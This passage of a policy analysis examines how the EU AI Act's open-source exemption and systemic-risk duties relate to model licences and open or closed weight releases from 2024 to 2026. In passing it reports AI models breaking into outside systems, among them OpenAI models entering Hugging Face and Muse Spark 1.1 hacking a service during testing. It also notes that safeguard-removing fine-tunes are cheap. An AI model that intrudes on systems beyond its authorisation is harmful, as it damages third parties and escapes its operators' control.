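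It is less clear whether Gemma's old terms qualify. They allowed commercial use and redistribution, but made both subject to a list of prohibited uses and let Google restrict any use it reasonably believed broke the terms. Some prohibitions look like the safety restrictions that the Commission accepts. Others, such as those on sexually explicit content and misleading claims of expertise, cover a lot of conduct that poses no significant risk to public safety. A regulator could accept the whole list, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.

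It is unclear whether the safety exception covers NVIDIA's guardrail clause, because the clause restricts how people may modify the model, while the exception mentions only restrictions on "applications or domains".

"Modified MIT" describes licences with quite different effects. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Although this condition depends on scale, it requires only attribution, so the licence probably qualifies for the exemption. The Kimi K3 licence requires a separate agreement above $20 million in group revenue (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). It doesn't qualify because it is a commercial licence with a size trigger.

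Mistral's own version has no revenue threshold. According to Cornelißen, a company that sells "model as a service", or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence for every commercial use of Large 4. The term covers services in which customers reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and largely control its inputs, parameters or training data. Companies that build the model into fixed features of a product need no separate licence. Cornelißen points out that the distinction is unclear for products in which customers can write almost any prompt.

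Meta's Muse Model License has a similar rule for hosting companies, but it applies only to those with more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). That rule alone disqualifies the licence. Products must also carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, which is ordinary attribution. The licence bars military and critical infrastructure uses as well. A ban on letting the model control a power grid might count as a proportionate safety measure, but a ban that also stopped a water company from using it for paperwork would not.

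### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Date | Model or event | Licence | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Gemma (Google) | Gemma terms | Probably not |
| May 2024 | Codestral (Mistral) | Mistral Non-Production License | No |
| Jul 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Mistral Research License | No |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Llama community licence | No |
| Aug 2024 | FLUX.1 [dev] (Black Forest Labs) | Non-commercial | No |
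| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | Llama community licence | No |
| Jul 2025 | *Commission publishes its guidelines* | | |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Nov 2025 | FLUX.2 [dev] (Black Forest Labs) | Non-commercial | No |
| Dec 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Apr 2026 | Gemma 4 (Google) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| May 2026 | NVIDIA's plan for future Nemotron and other families | OpenMDW | Yes |
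| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Custom, with revenue trigger | No |
| Aug 2026 | *Commission can fine model providers* | | |
| Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Muse Model License | No |
| Oct 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | No |

Mistral has changed direction twice. In 2024 and early 2025, it used Apache for most of its small models and research licences for its large ones. *Model weights*, a page of Mistral's documentation from that period, describes all of them as open source and invites anyone who needs a commercial licence to get in touch. In December 2025, Mistral released both versions of Mistral Large 3 under Apache. It first offered Large 4 as a paid preview, then released the weights on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4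 model*). Mistral now labels the licence "open-weight", which is more accurate than "open source" was for the models under research licences.

Meta released models under two kinds of licence within ten weeks. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers, has an Apache licence, according to Digital Matters' *Meta's Muse Glimmer Is Apache 2.0 and Runs on One GPU* (2026). Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, has a restrictive licence. Meta trained Glimmer on data from its proprietary Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), so Glimmer is a small open model distilled from a closed flagship. If the Commission regarded the two as one model and the flagship posed systemic risk, Glimmer would lose its exemption despite its Apache licence.

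NVIDIA's change is the broadest. In May 2026 it announced that it would use OpenMDW, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation, for future releases in four families of models. At least one such release has followed, since Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a compressed copy of a newer Nemotron model, carries the OpenMDW-1.1 tag. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own website, counts 12 groups of publishers that had used the licence for 48 models or sets of models by the end of August 2026.

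### Does the pattern fit the exemption?

The licence changes fit the AI Act's incentives in one respect. The models that moved to permissive licences are mostly well below 10^25 FLOP, where a qualifying licence removes duties. The models given restrictive licences in 2026 are close to that threshold or above it. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion training tokens. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion and would reach it after about 40 trillion, as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Kimi K3 is probably already over it. If these models are above the threshold, their developers lost nothing under the Act by adding a hosting clause.

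But a company unaware of the Act might well make the same choices. Large models cost more to train, and most users need a cloud service to run them, so developers have more hosting income to protect. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight NVIDIA B300 chips, according to Cornelißen, while Glimmer runs on one consumer graphics card. Mistral was already splitting its range this way in 2024, a year before providers had any duties under the Act.

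Cases where the two explanations predict different choices are more informative, and most of them fit the commercial explanation better. Black Forest Labs kept non-commercial terms for FLUX.2 [dev] four months after the guidelines made clear that such terms disqualify a model from the exemption. NVIDIA promised to use the OpenMDW licence for whole families of models, including any that cross the systemic-risk threshold and so can't benefit from the exemption.

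The timing of the licence changes doesn't suggest that the Act prompted them either. The permissive releases are spread over a year, whereas changes prompted by the guidelines should have come fairly soon after them or just before fines became possible. Developers could have anticipated the guidelines, since the Act's preamble already required free use and redistribution in 2024, but the preamble did not mention user caps or commercial licences for specific uses.

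A clearer sign would be a developer relicensing an old model. Google, for example, has until August 2027 to document Gemma 3, and could avoid that work by releasing the model under the Apache licence. Since Gemma 4 has replaced Gemma 3, Google would have little commercial reason to relicense it.

### The reasons developers gave

Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the post announcing the Apache licence, lists the benefits as autonomy, control and clarity, and says developers would no longer need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". On its developer forum, Google described the release as a response to what people building with AI need next. Both posts mention that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times, and neither mentions European law. Google presumably wanted downloads to keep growing, and a licence that company lawyers already know removes one obstacle.

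OpenAI gave similar reasons for gpt-oss, telling developers that the Apache licence would let them build without copyleft conditions (rules that make people share their changes) or patent risk. It had already ruled out a user cap around the end of March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticising Meta, wrote that OpenAI would not do anything as silly as barring services with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines about three weeks later.

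When it announced Large 4, Mistral wrote that it wants to give organisations the power to own, customise and control their AI, and stressed that it had trained the model in Europe. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that the "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. Neither company explained the hosting clause in these announcements.

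In September 2026, when Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of its newest model, a journalist wrote in The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that the decision was partly about compliance with the AI Act, because the open-source exemption does not cover licences with user thresholds or models with systemic risk. Six weeks later Meta published an earlier version of the model with a revenue threshold in its licence. Evidently Meta either did not think the exemption justified changing its terms or did not expect the model to qualify.

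Companies do not always publish their legal reasoning, so a licence announcement that doesn't mention the Act is weak evidence that the Act played no part. A firm that changed its licence to avoid paperwork would probably still talk about freedom for developers. But Google, OpenAI and Mistral have all signed the Code of Practice and already document other models, so documenting one more would add little work. Mistral is also based in the EU, so it never needed a representative there.

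### Rival explanations

Competition from China explains the timing better than the Act does. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and moved V3 to MIT in March. Alibaba had required large companies to ask permission to use Qwen2.5 72B, but published all the Qwen3 models under Apache that April. Western companies that wanted developers to build on their models then had to compete with strong models that anyone could use for any purpose. Shortly after R1 appeared, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source.

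The later move towards restrictions also started in China. Moonshot AI put its $20 million trigger on Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Meta used the same figure in October. Meta may have copied it, or both may have picked a convenient round number, but the figure has no basis in EU law. Chinese developers moved first both in loosening licences and in tightening them, which suggests that companies pay more attention to one another's licences than to EU regulation.

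Customers have also pushed for permissive terms. In *License*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, mrfakename asked whether Mistral would switch a model from its Non-Production License to Apache. The reply quoted the ban on commercial use and advised people to avoid these models. Microsoft later promoted Mistral Large 3 to business customers by citing its Apache licence and its availability without regional restrictions.

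Standard licences also simplify legal review. A company that adopts a model under custom terms has to pay someone to read them, and again when the terms change. The exemption itself gives these companies no reason to prefer a qualifying licence. If anything, it leaves them worse off, because an exempt provider does not have to give them any documentation.

The exemption could still have been the deciding factor for some small developers. The well-known cases cannot show this, because they all involve companies for which the saving is trivial.

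### Openness in name only

Critics worry that the exemption rewards developers for looking open while they withhold the most important information. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, made this case in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). Using public evidence, they rated more than 45 text and image generators as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including the training data, weights, code, licence, scientific papers and means of access.

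Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that many models advertised as open source were at best open-weight, and that developers often withheld information about training and fine-tuning data. BLOOMZ, from an international research project, ranked near the top for openness, and Meta's Llama 2 near the bottom. They concluded that openness comes in degrees and has several parts. They warned that if the law relied on the licence alone, companies would focus their lobbying on the law's definition of an open licence.

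The study is good evidence of what developers published in early 2024. It does not show that the Act influenced those choices, since developers were already withholding data before they had any duties to avoid. An overall ranking also depends on how much each feature counts. For example, a peer-reviewed paper is useful, but few users would accept one in place of the model's weights.

Researchers at the same university now run the European Open Source AI Index, which applies similar criteria to newer models. They check whether approved open-source licences cover the whole project, including data sources and training code, a far stricter licence test than the Commission's. The index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records an Apache licence and downloadable weights, but no information on the pre-training or fine-tuning data. On the day Mistral released the model, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company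 of "open-washing", while Microsoft was marketing the model as "fully open".

Liesenfeld also argued that nobody can properly evaluate the model's performance or test its compliance without documented data. This overstates the problem for performance, because anyone with enough hardware can run the weights on new tests. But outsiders cannot easily find out whether older test questions were in the training data, or whether Mistral respected copyright opt-outs. Another version of the European Open Source AI Index's entry mistakenly gives February 2025 as the release date and cites the page of a much older Mistral model as evidence about fine-tuning data.

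The July 2025 guidelines addressed part of the criticism. Llama was the standard example of a model that its developer called open source while restricting its use, and the Commission's examples clearly exclude it. The guidelines also specify what developers must publish about using a model, so uploading weights with no explanation is not enough. The compulsory summaries of training content should eventually fill some of the gaps shown in the index.

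An exempt developer can still withhold its data and does not have to give the AI Office technical documentation. The lack of a documented compute figure is particularly awkward because that figure determines whether the developer was entitled to the exemption. The AI Office can request the figure, but only once it suspects a problem.

To close this gap, legislators would probably have to amend Article 53, which lists weights, architecture and usage information but not data. If they added training data to the list, Mistral Large 3, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss would lose the exemption. Their developers would almost certainly write the documentation rather than publish their data, because publication could expose them to copyright claims and help their competitors. The exemption would then go mainly to projects such as OLMo, which already publish their data.

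## Keeping the strongest models closed or out of the EU

The Act puts the same duties on open and closed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a permissive licence removes none of them. Developers still have to decide whether to publish the weights, and whether to do so in the EU. Some of the duties are harder to meet once anyone can download the weights, which could be a reason to keep a strong model on the company's own servers. However, most companies that did this made that choice before the duties applied, and they still sell their closed models in the EU.

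### Why the same duties can weigh more on open weights

The provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing and mitigating the model's risks throughout development, market availability and use. A company that hosts its model can do this after launch by filtering requests, looking for accounts that seem to be planning an attack, retraining the model when someone finds a way around its safeguards, or switching it off. A developer that has published the weights can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it.

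People can also change the weights. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute. The European Commission normally treats the person modifying a model as its provider only if the modification uses at least a third of the original training compute. For Inkling, the American open model that slightly exceeds the threshold, a third is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the systemic risk. This implies that it expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

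Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open model can take it off Hugging Face in minutes, but can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. Serious incidents are also harder to report for open models, because the developer doesn't have the logs a host would have and may learn of an incident from the news.

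Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to releasing a systemic-risk model only if they judge the risk acceptable. One mitigation the Code suggests is giving access in stages, for instance by not publishing the weights at first. This is probably the closest the EU rules come to recommending that developers keep a model closed, though it is only one option on a list.

However, providers of the strongest models have the same duties whether the models are open or closed, so the Act gives them a reason to close a model only if doing so makes its risks easier to mitigate. Publishing the weights also removes one duty, because the Code requires signatories to protect weights from theft only until they are public.

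Releasing a model openly makes the duties harder to meet, but how much harder depends on what the model can do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the level its own policy treats as high risk. A developer that can show this about a model has much less need to monitor how people use it. If a model could substantially help an attacker, an honest assessment might rule out publishing the weights. OpenAI ran these tests under its own policy, on a model with an estimated half of the threshold compute, so a careful developer would do much of this testing without the Act.

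Safeguards can reduce a model's performance only slightly. Meta gave Muse Spark Open, the large model it published in October 2026, additional safety training because of the risks specific to open weights. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a widely used index of AI capability by one point. Meta also recommends in the model card that developers add their own guardrails. It could enforce such guardrails on a service it hosts, but not on people who run the weights themselves.

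Some critics oppose regulating a model's risks at all. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a 2025 newsletter article, compares regulating them to limiting the inherent risk of electric motors, which would only produce useless motors. If the law covered only applications, open developers would not have to worry about copies they can't control. But rules for applications would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to carry out an attack and never puts a product on the market.

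### Selling access to the strongest model

OpenAI has offered its main models only as a service since GPT-3 in 2020. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training details, citing competition and safety. EU legislators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. Google launched Gemini as a closed model that month, and Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model.

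Revenue is an obvious reason to keep models closed. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the Llama models gave Meta influence over other developers while its rivals earned more revenue by selling access to theirs.

The Act still applies to a closed model when its developer sells access to it in the EU. Meta launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the same date for the model's entry into the EU market and names Meta Platforms Ireland as its provider. Meta therefore accepted the EU duties for its closed flagship from launch. The exemption would have helped Meta even less than most American developers, because an Irish provider doesn't need an authorised representative anyway.

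Meta has since updated the summary. *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation by the Irish research group AIAL, scores it 72 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness.

### A smaller open model beside a closed one

Google has published Gemma models alongside Gemini since February 2024. OpenAI added gpt-oss to its closed GPT line in August 2025, and Meta published Muse Glimmer a year later. Offering a small open model alongside a closed one fits the Act well, since only the small model is likely to be eligible for the exemption. It also lets the companies keep their most valuable models closed while getting developers used to their tools.

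Companies also give away smaller models and sell access to larger ones where the Act has much less influence. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. ByteDance, which offers its closed Doubao models mainly in China, released an open 36-billion-parameter model that August. Both companies had a commercial reason to do this regardless of EU law.

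The timing of gpt-oss also suggests that OpenAI cared little about the EU deadline. OpenAI had planned to publish the model in July 2025, but Sam Altman postponed it for more safety tests, writing that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. The company released it on 5 August, three days after the duties began to apply to new models. A July release would have given it until August 2027 to comply with the duties that the exemption leaves in place.

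### Excluding the EU by licence

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, everywhere except in the EU. The Verge's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* quotes a spokesperson who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Many readers probably assumed the spokesperson meant the AI Act, because the EU had finalised the Act's compliance deadlines only a week earlier.

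Meta's decision seems to have been mainly about data protection. Axios, which broke the story, reported that Meta's problem was how to train on European users' data while complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A month earlier, at the request of the Irish data protection authority, Meta had paused a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

Meta introduced the exclusion in the acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 in September 2024. It grants no licence for the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, but the text-only models have no such restriction. Llama 4's policy has the same clause, which covers the whole release because all the models can process images. Both policies let people in the EU use products that others have built with the models.

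Tencent, a Chinese internet company, licenses Hunyuan-Large, a language model from November 2024, everywhere except the EU. Several later Hunyuan licences also exclude the UK and South Korea. Tencent forbids using the models or their output outside the licensed territory. It does not appear to have explained these exclusions. The AI Act cannot be the whole reason, because the UK has no equivalent law, but all three places have strict data protection laws.

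| Model | Who or what the licence excludes | Products for EU users | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 multimodal models | People and companies based in the EU | Allowed | Probably below 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | People and companies based in the EU | Allowed | 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Hunyuan-Large | All use in the EU | Forbidden | About 2.2 × 10^24 |

These models are all below, or probably below, the systemic-risk threshold. In the same month that Meta announced the multimodal exclusion, it released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with almost four times the threshold compute and whose licence does not exclude the EU. A company trying to escape the systemic-risk duties would have kept Llama 3.1 405B out of the EU and allowed the multimodal models in.

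It is also doubtful whether Meta's clause would work for that purpose. According to the European Commission, if a developer supplies a model outside the EU to another company, which then builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model on the EU market, including as part of other companies' products, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider instead.

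Meta's policy explicitly allows products for EU users, so it probably fails this test. Tencent bans all use in the EU, which is much closer to what the Commission describes. The Commission published the test in July 2025, after both companies had written these terms.

The Commission has not clearly said whether a licence term excluding the EU is enough to keep a model off the EU market if people there can still download it. A cautious developer would also block downloads from the EU.

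An effective exclusion moves the duties to someone who may struggle to meet them. A start-up that sold a product in the EU based on an excluded model would have to summarise training data it had never seen. It would also be breaking the licence, so careful companies will probably not build such products.

### Using a model only in-house

A company can also keep a strong model for its own staff. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company can train and test a model without yet having to meet the Act's obligations for it.

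The Commission considers a model to be on the market once it becomes essential to a product or service for others, or once its use affects the rights of people in the EU, even if no customer has direct access to it. Under the lifecycle rule, an internal version of a model that a company already sells in the EU is also likely to be subject to the Act's duties, however the company uses it.

| Internal use | Does the model count as on the EU market? |
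|---|---|
| Testing a new model before launch | No |
| Screening job applicants in the EU | Yes, because it affects their rights |
| Running a step that a service for EU customers depends on | Yes |
| Drafting internal memos | Probably not |
| Research on future models | Unclear |
| Any use of a variant of a model already sold in the EU | Probably, as part of the same model |

The research case matters most because AI companies increasingly use their models to develop new ones. A company might say that this use is research and so falls outside the definition. A regulator could reply that the internal model is essential to a product, because the company can no longer produce its commercial models without it. The regulator's argument could also cover a teacher model such as Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta appears never to have released.

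The Commission's reading could fail in court. The Act defines placing on the market as supplying a model for distribution or use, and a company that uses its own model does not supply it to anyone. The Commission relies on Recital 97 in the preamble, under which the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission infers that the duties apply to other internal processes, but a preamble can only guide interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself.

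In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. Andrš cites OpenAI's technical report, which found that an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role", and warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

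The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents. According to Uuk, it wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices. This request doesn't show whether the Act covers a model that a company never releases, because both companies also sell systemic-risk models in the EU and have to answer questions about those.

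Keeping a model in-house makes little sense as a way to avoid the Act, because the company would give up all sales of the model to save perhaps a million euros. A company is more likely to keep a model internal because it is still testing the model, lacks the chips to serve it to customers, or wants to use it before competitors can learn from it.

### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta is the best case for testing the Act's influence because it used to publish its strongest models and then stopped. The next table lists its decisions alongside the dates of the EU rules.

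| Date | Decision or rule | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|
| Jul 2024 | Publishes Llama 3.1 405B; withholds a future multimodal model from the EU | For withholding: unpredictable regulation |
| Aug 2024 | *AI Act enters into force* | |
| Apr 2025 | Publishes Llama 4 with an EU exclusion | |
| Jul 2025 | Refuses to sign the Code of Practice | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the Act |
| Jul 2025 | Says it will be careful about what it publishes | Safety risks of superintelligence |
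| Aug 2025 | *Duties begin for new models* | |
| Apr 2026 | Launches Muse Spark as a closed model | |
| Aug 2026 | *Commission can fine providers* | |
| Aug 2026 | Publishes Muse Glimmer; promises the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | Power should not rest with a few companies; competition with China |
| Oct 2026 | Keeps Muse Wonder closed; publishes Muse Spark Open | For keeping its best models closed: security and performance |

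The timing of Meta's announcements in July 2025 most suggests a link to the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign the Code. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote on 30 July that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The duties took effect three days later. But Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason, and Meta was reorganising its AI work at the time after a disappointing response to Llama 4. It had also hired expensive researchers and needed to recover the cost.

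The Act explains Meta's later actions even less well. When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark in April, Quartz (2026) reported that the company hoped to release future versions openly. In August 2026, a week after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, Meta promised to do so with version 1.2. If Meta had closed its models for fear of the EU rules, that new power would have given it more reason to keep them closed. Zuckerberg did complain in an essay about hurdles for open models, but according to Nolan he was urging Washington to remove them, and the disadvantages he listed included access to training data.

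Meta then published the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of the model, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. By then, Meta was already offering version 1.3 and the still stronger Muse Wonder. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) noted that when Meta launched Wonder on 12 October, it had not said whether it would publish the weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later explained that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance.

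*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) gives that explanation and also presents the release as a way to benefit from the Act's exemption. The claim about the exemption is almost certainly wrong, because the revenue threshold in the model's licence disqualifies it. Kitson also notes that keeping Wonder closed is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

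Meta had reason to worry about security, because Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing. The Next Web, however, attributes the hack largely to a supplier that had left test environments online without safeguards. Holding back the newest model while publishing the previous one also makes commercial sense, since customers who want the best performance still have to pay Meta for it.

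Because of the lifecycle rule, releasing Muse Spark Open probably gave Meta no new set of legal duties under the Act. The model appears to come from the same pre-training run as the closed version 1.2. If so, the Commission considers the two to be one model, and Meta already had to meet whatever duties applied to it. Publishing the weights did add the extra safety work, and Meta can't withdraw copies of them.

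### Who signed the Code

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to work out its own way to comply with the Act, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Kaplan argued that the Act would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to delay the rules.

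Open weights were not among the reported reasons, but they could have played a part. Meta was then the best-known American developer of open models above the threshold, and a commitment to withdraw models if their risks become unacceptable is awkward for such a company. This is speculation, though, and Meta had been fighting other EU technology laws for years.

Developers of both open and closed models signed the Code. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep their best models closed, and IBM and Mistral, which publish many of theirs. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies can sign without liking the rules. Google said when it signed that it still feared the Act and the Code would slow AI development in Europe, and Mistral's chief executive had signed the letter asking for a delay only a week before the company endorsed the Code.

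No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code for models in August 2025. Large Chinese developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Meta signed the labelling code, so its objection in 2025 was evidently to the Code for models and not to EU codes in general.

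### Mistral's split

Mistral began by publishing open models, but in February 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, it launched its first Large model only as a paid service. It did the same with Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, three months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Mistral published the weights of Large 3 in December 2025 and those of Large 4 in October 2026, when the Commission could already impose fines.

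Mistral's most closed period therefore came before the systemic-risk duties and its most open releases came after, the reverse of what one would expect if the duties made it close its models. Its business explains this better. Mistral has to earn money from models that larger rivals can often beat, and downloadable weights help it attract European customers who want to run AI on their own machines. Large 4's licence restricts hosting companies, which protects some of the income that Mistral earlier protected by keeping its weights private.

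### Open models above the threshold

Thinking Machines Lab put Inkling, an open model above 10^25 FLOP, on the EU market in July 2026, which suggests that the duties don't make it impractical to publish weights. Kimi K3 is probably another such model, and Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 could be above the threshold too.

These companies could meet the Article 55 duties in different ways. Mistral can follow the Code it signed. Meta could point to its own risk framework and its report that Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds for release. Thinking Machines Lab may prefer to argue that its model is not among the most advanced.

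Such an argument could work for several of these models. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models that came out earlier. A developer can plausibly claim that its model adds little risk if people can already download a stronger one. A very strong open release therefore makes it easier for the next developer to make this claim and publish its weights.

NVIDIA, Meta and Mistral have until August 2027 to bring the large open models they published in the summer of 2024 into compliance. xAI probably has the same deadline for Grok-2, which was first offered as a service in 2024. All four will have to decide whether an obsolete model is worth the work. If they remove the weights from public repositories shortly before the deadline, that would be much better evidence of the Act's effect than anything so far.

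### How much of the closure the Act explains

The Act does little to explain why developers kept their strongest models closed through 2026. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had kept leading models closed before the Act entered into force. Alibaba and ByteDance made similar choices while earning most of their money in China. The American companies sell their closed models in Europe, where they must meet the Act's full duties.

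Chinese developers may soon have a stronger reason than the AI Act to close their models. Huxiu reports that China is considering limits on exporting the weights of its most advanced models. Even running a Chinese model on a cloud server in the EU might count as exporting technology. If Chinese companies publish less in 2027, researchers would need to check whether China had imposed such limits before attributing the drop to the AI Act.

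The Act is most likely to matter to a developer that has a model close to the frontier but no hosting business or existing safety team, and that wants to publish the weights for reputation or research. None of the developers above fits this description. Such a developer would bear the full cost of the systemic-risk duties with no revenue to cover it, and it could not use the cheaper mitigations available to companies that host their models. It might publish nothing, and outsiders would probably never hear of the model. The available cases would then understate the Act's effect, though few organisations can afford to train a model near the frontier without selling access to it.

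As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a developer releasing the weights of a model trained with well over 10^25 FLOP elsewhere but blocking the EU and naming the systemic-risk duties as the reason. Such a case would be clear evidence that those duties keep some of the strongest models out of the EU.

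## What these choices mean for the spread of capable models

Developers mostly keep their strongest models closed and publish weaker ones, so the models people can download lag behind the ones companies sell. Most of this lag is the time that developers of open models need to catch up with closed ones. Holding back finished weights adds little to it. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) postponed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 about two months after promising it.

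After a developer publishes a model's weights, others compress them, adapt them and run them on their own machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day in a period, using its own capability index, and averages the results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a statistical model from educational testing. Two more sources measure only hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),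 and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index.

| Source | What it measured | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, best open model | Jan 2023 – Oct 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General capability, best open model | Jan – May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General capability, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
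| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 | Jul 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 Dec 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Hacking, open models of Jan – Sep 2025 | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Jul 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | Oct 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, found eight. In its method, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

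p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then rescales capability so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds. V4-Pro did as well as the leaders in mathematics but much worse on private tests of abstract reasoning and software engineering.

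*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lag closed ones, by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The lag may be larger on private benchmarks because developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public ones.

The measured lag also depends on statistical choices. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four. All these methods ignore models that companies use only internally, so the true gap is probably larger.

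The gap between open and closed models shows no clear trend between 2025 and late 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap grew from about 7 points to 8, but the uncertainty range for 2026 (7 to 11) includes the old value. AISI saw the gap in hacking narrow by July, but Barry's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but none of the other measurements suggests this.

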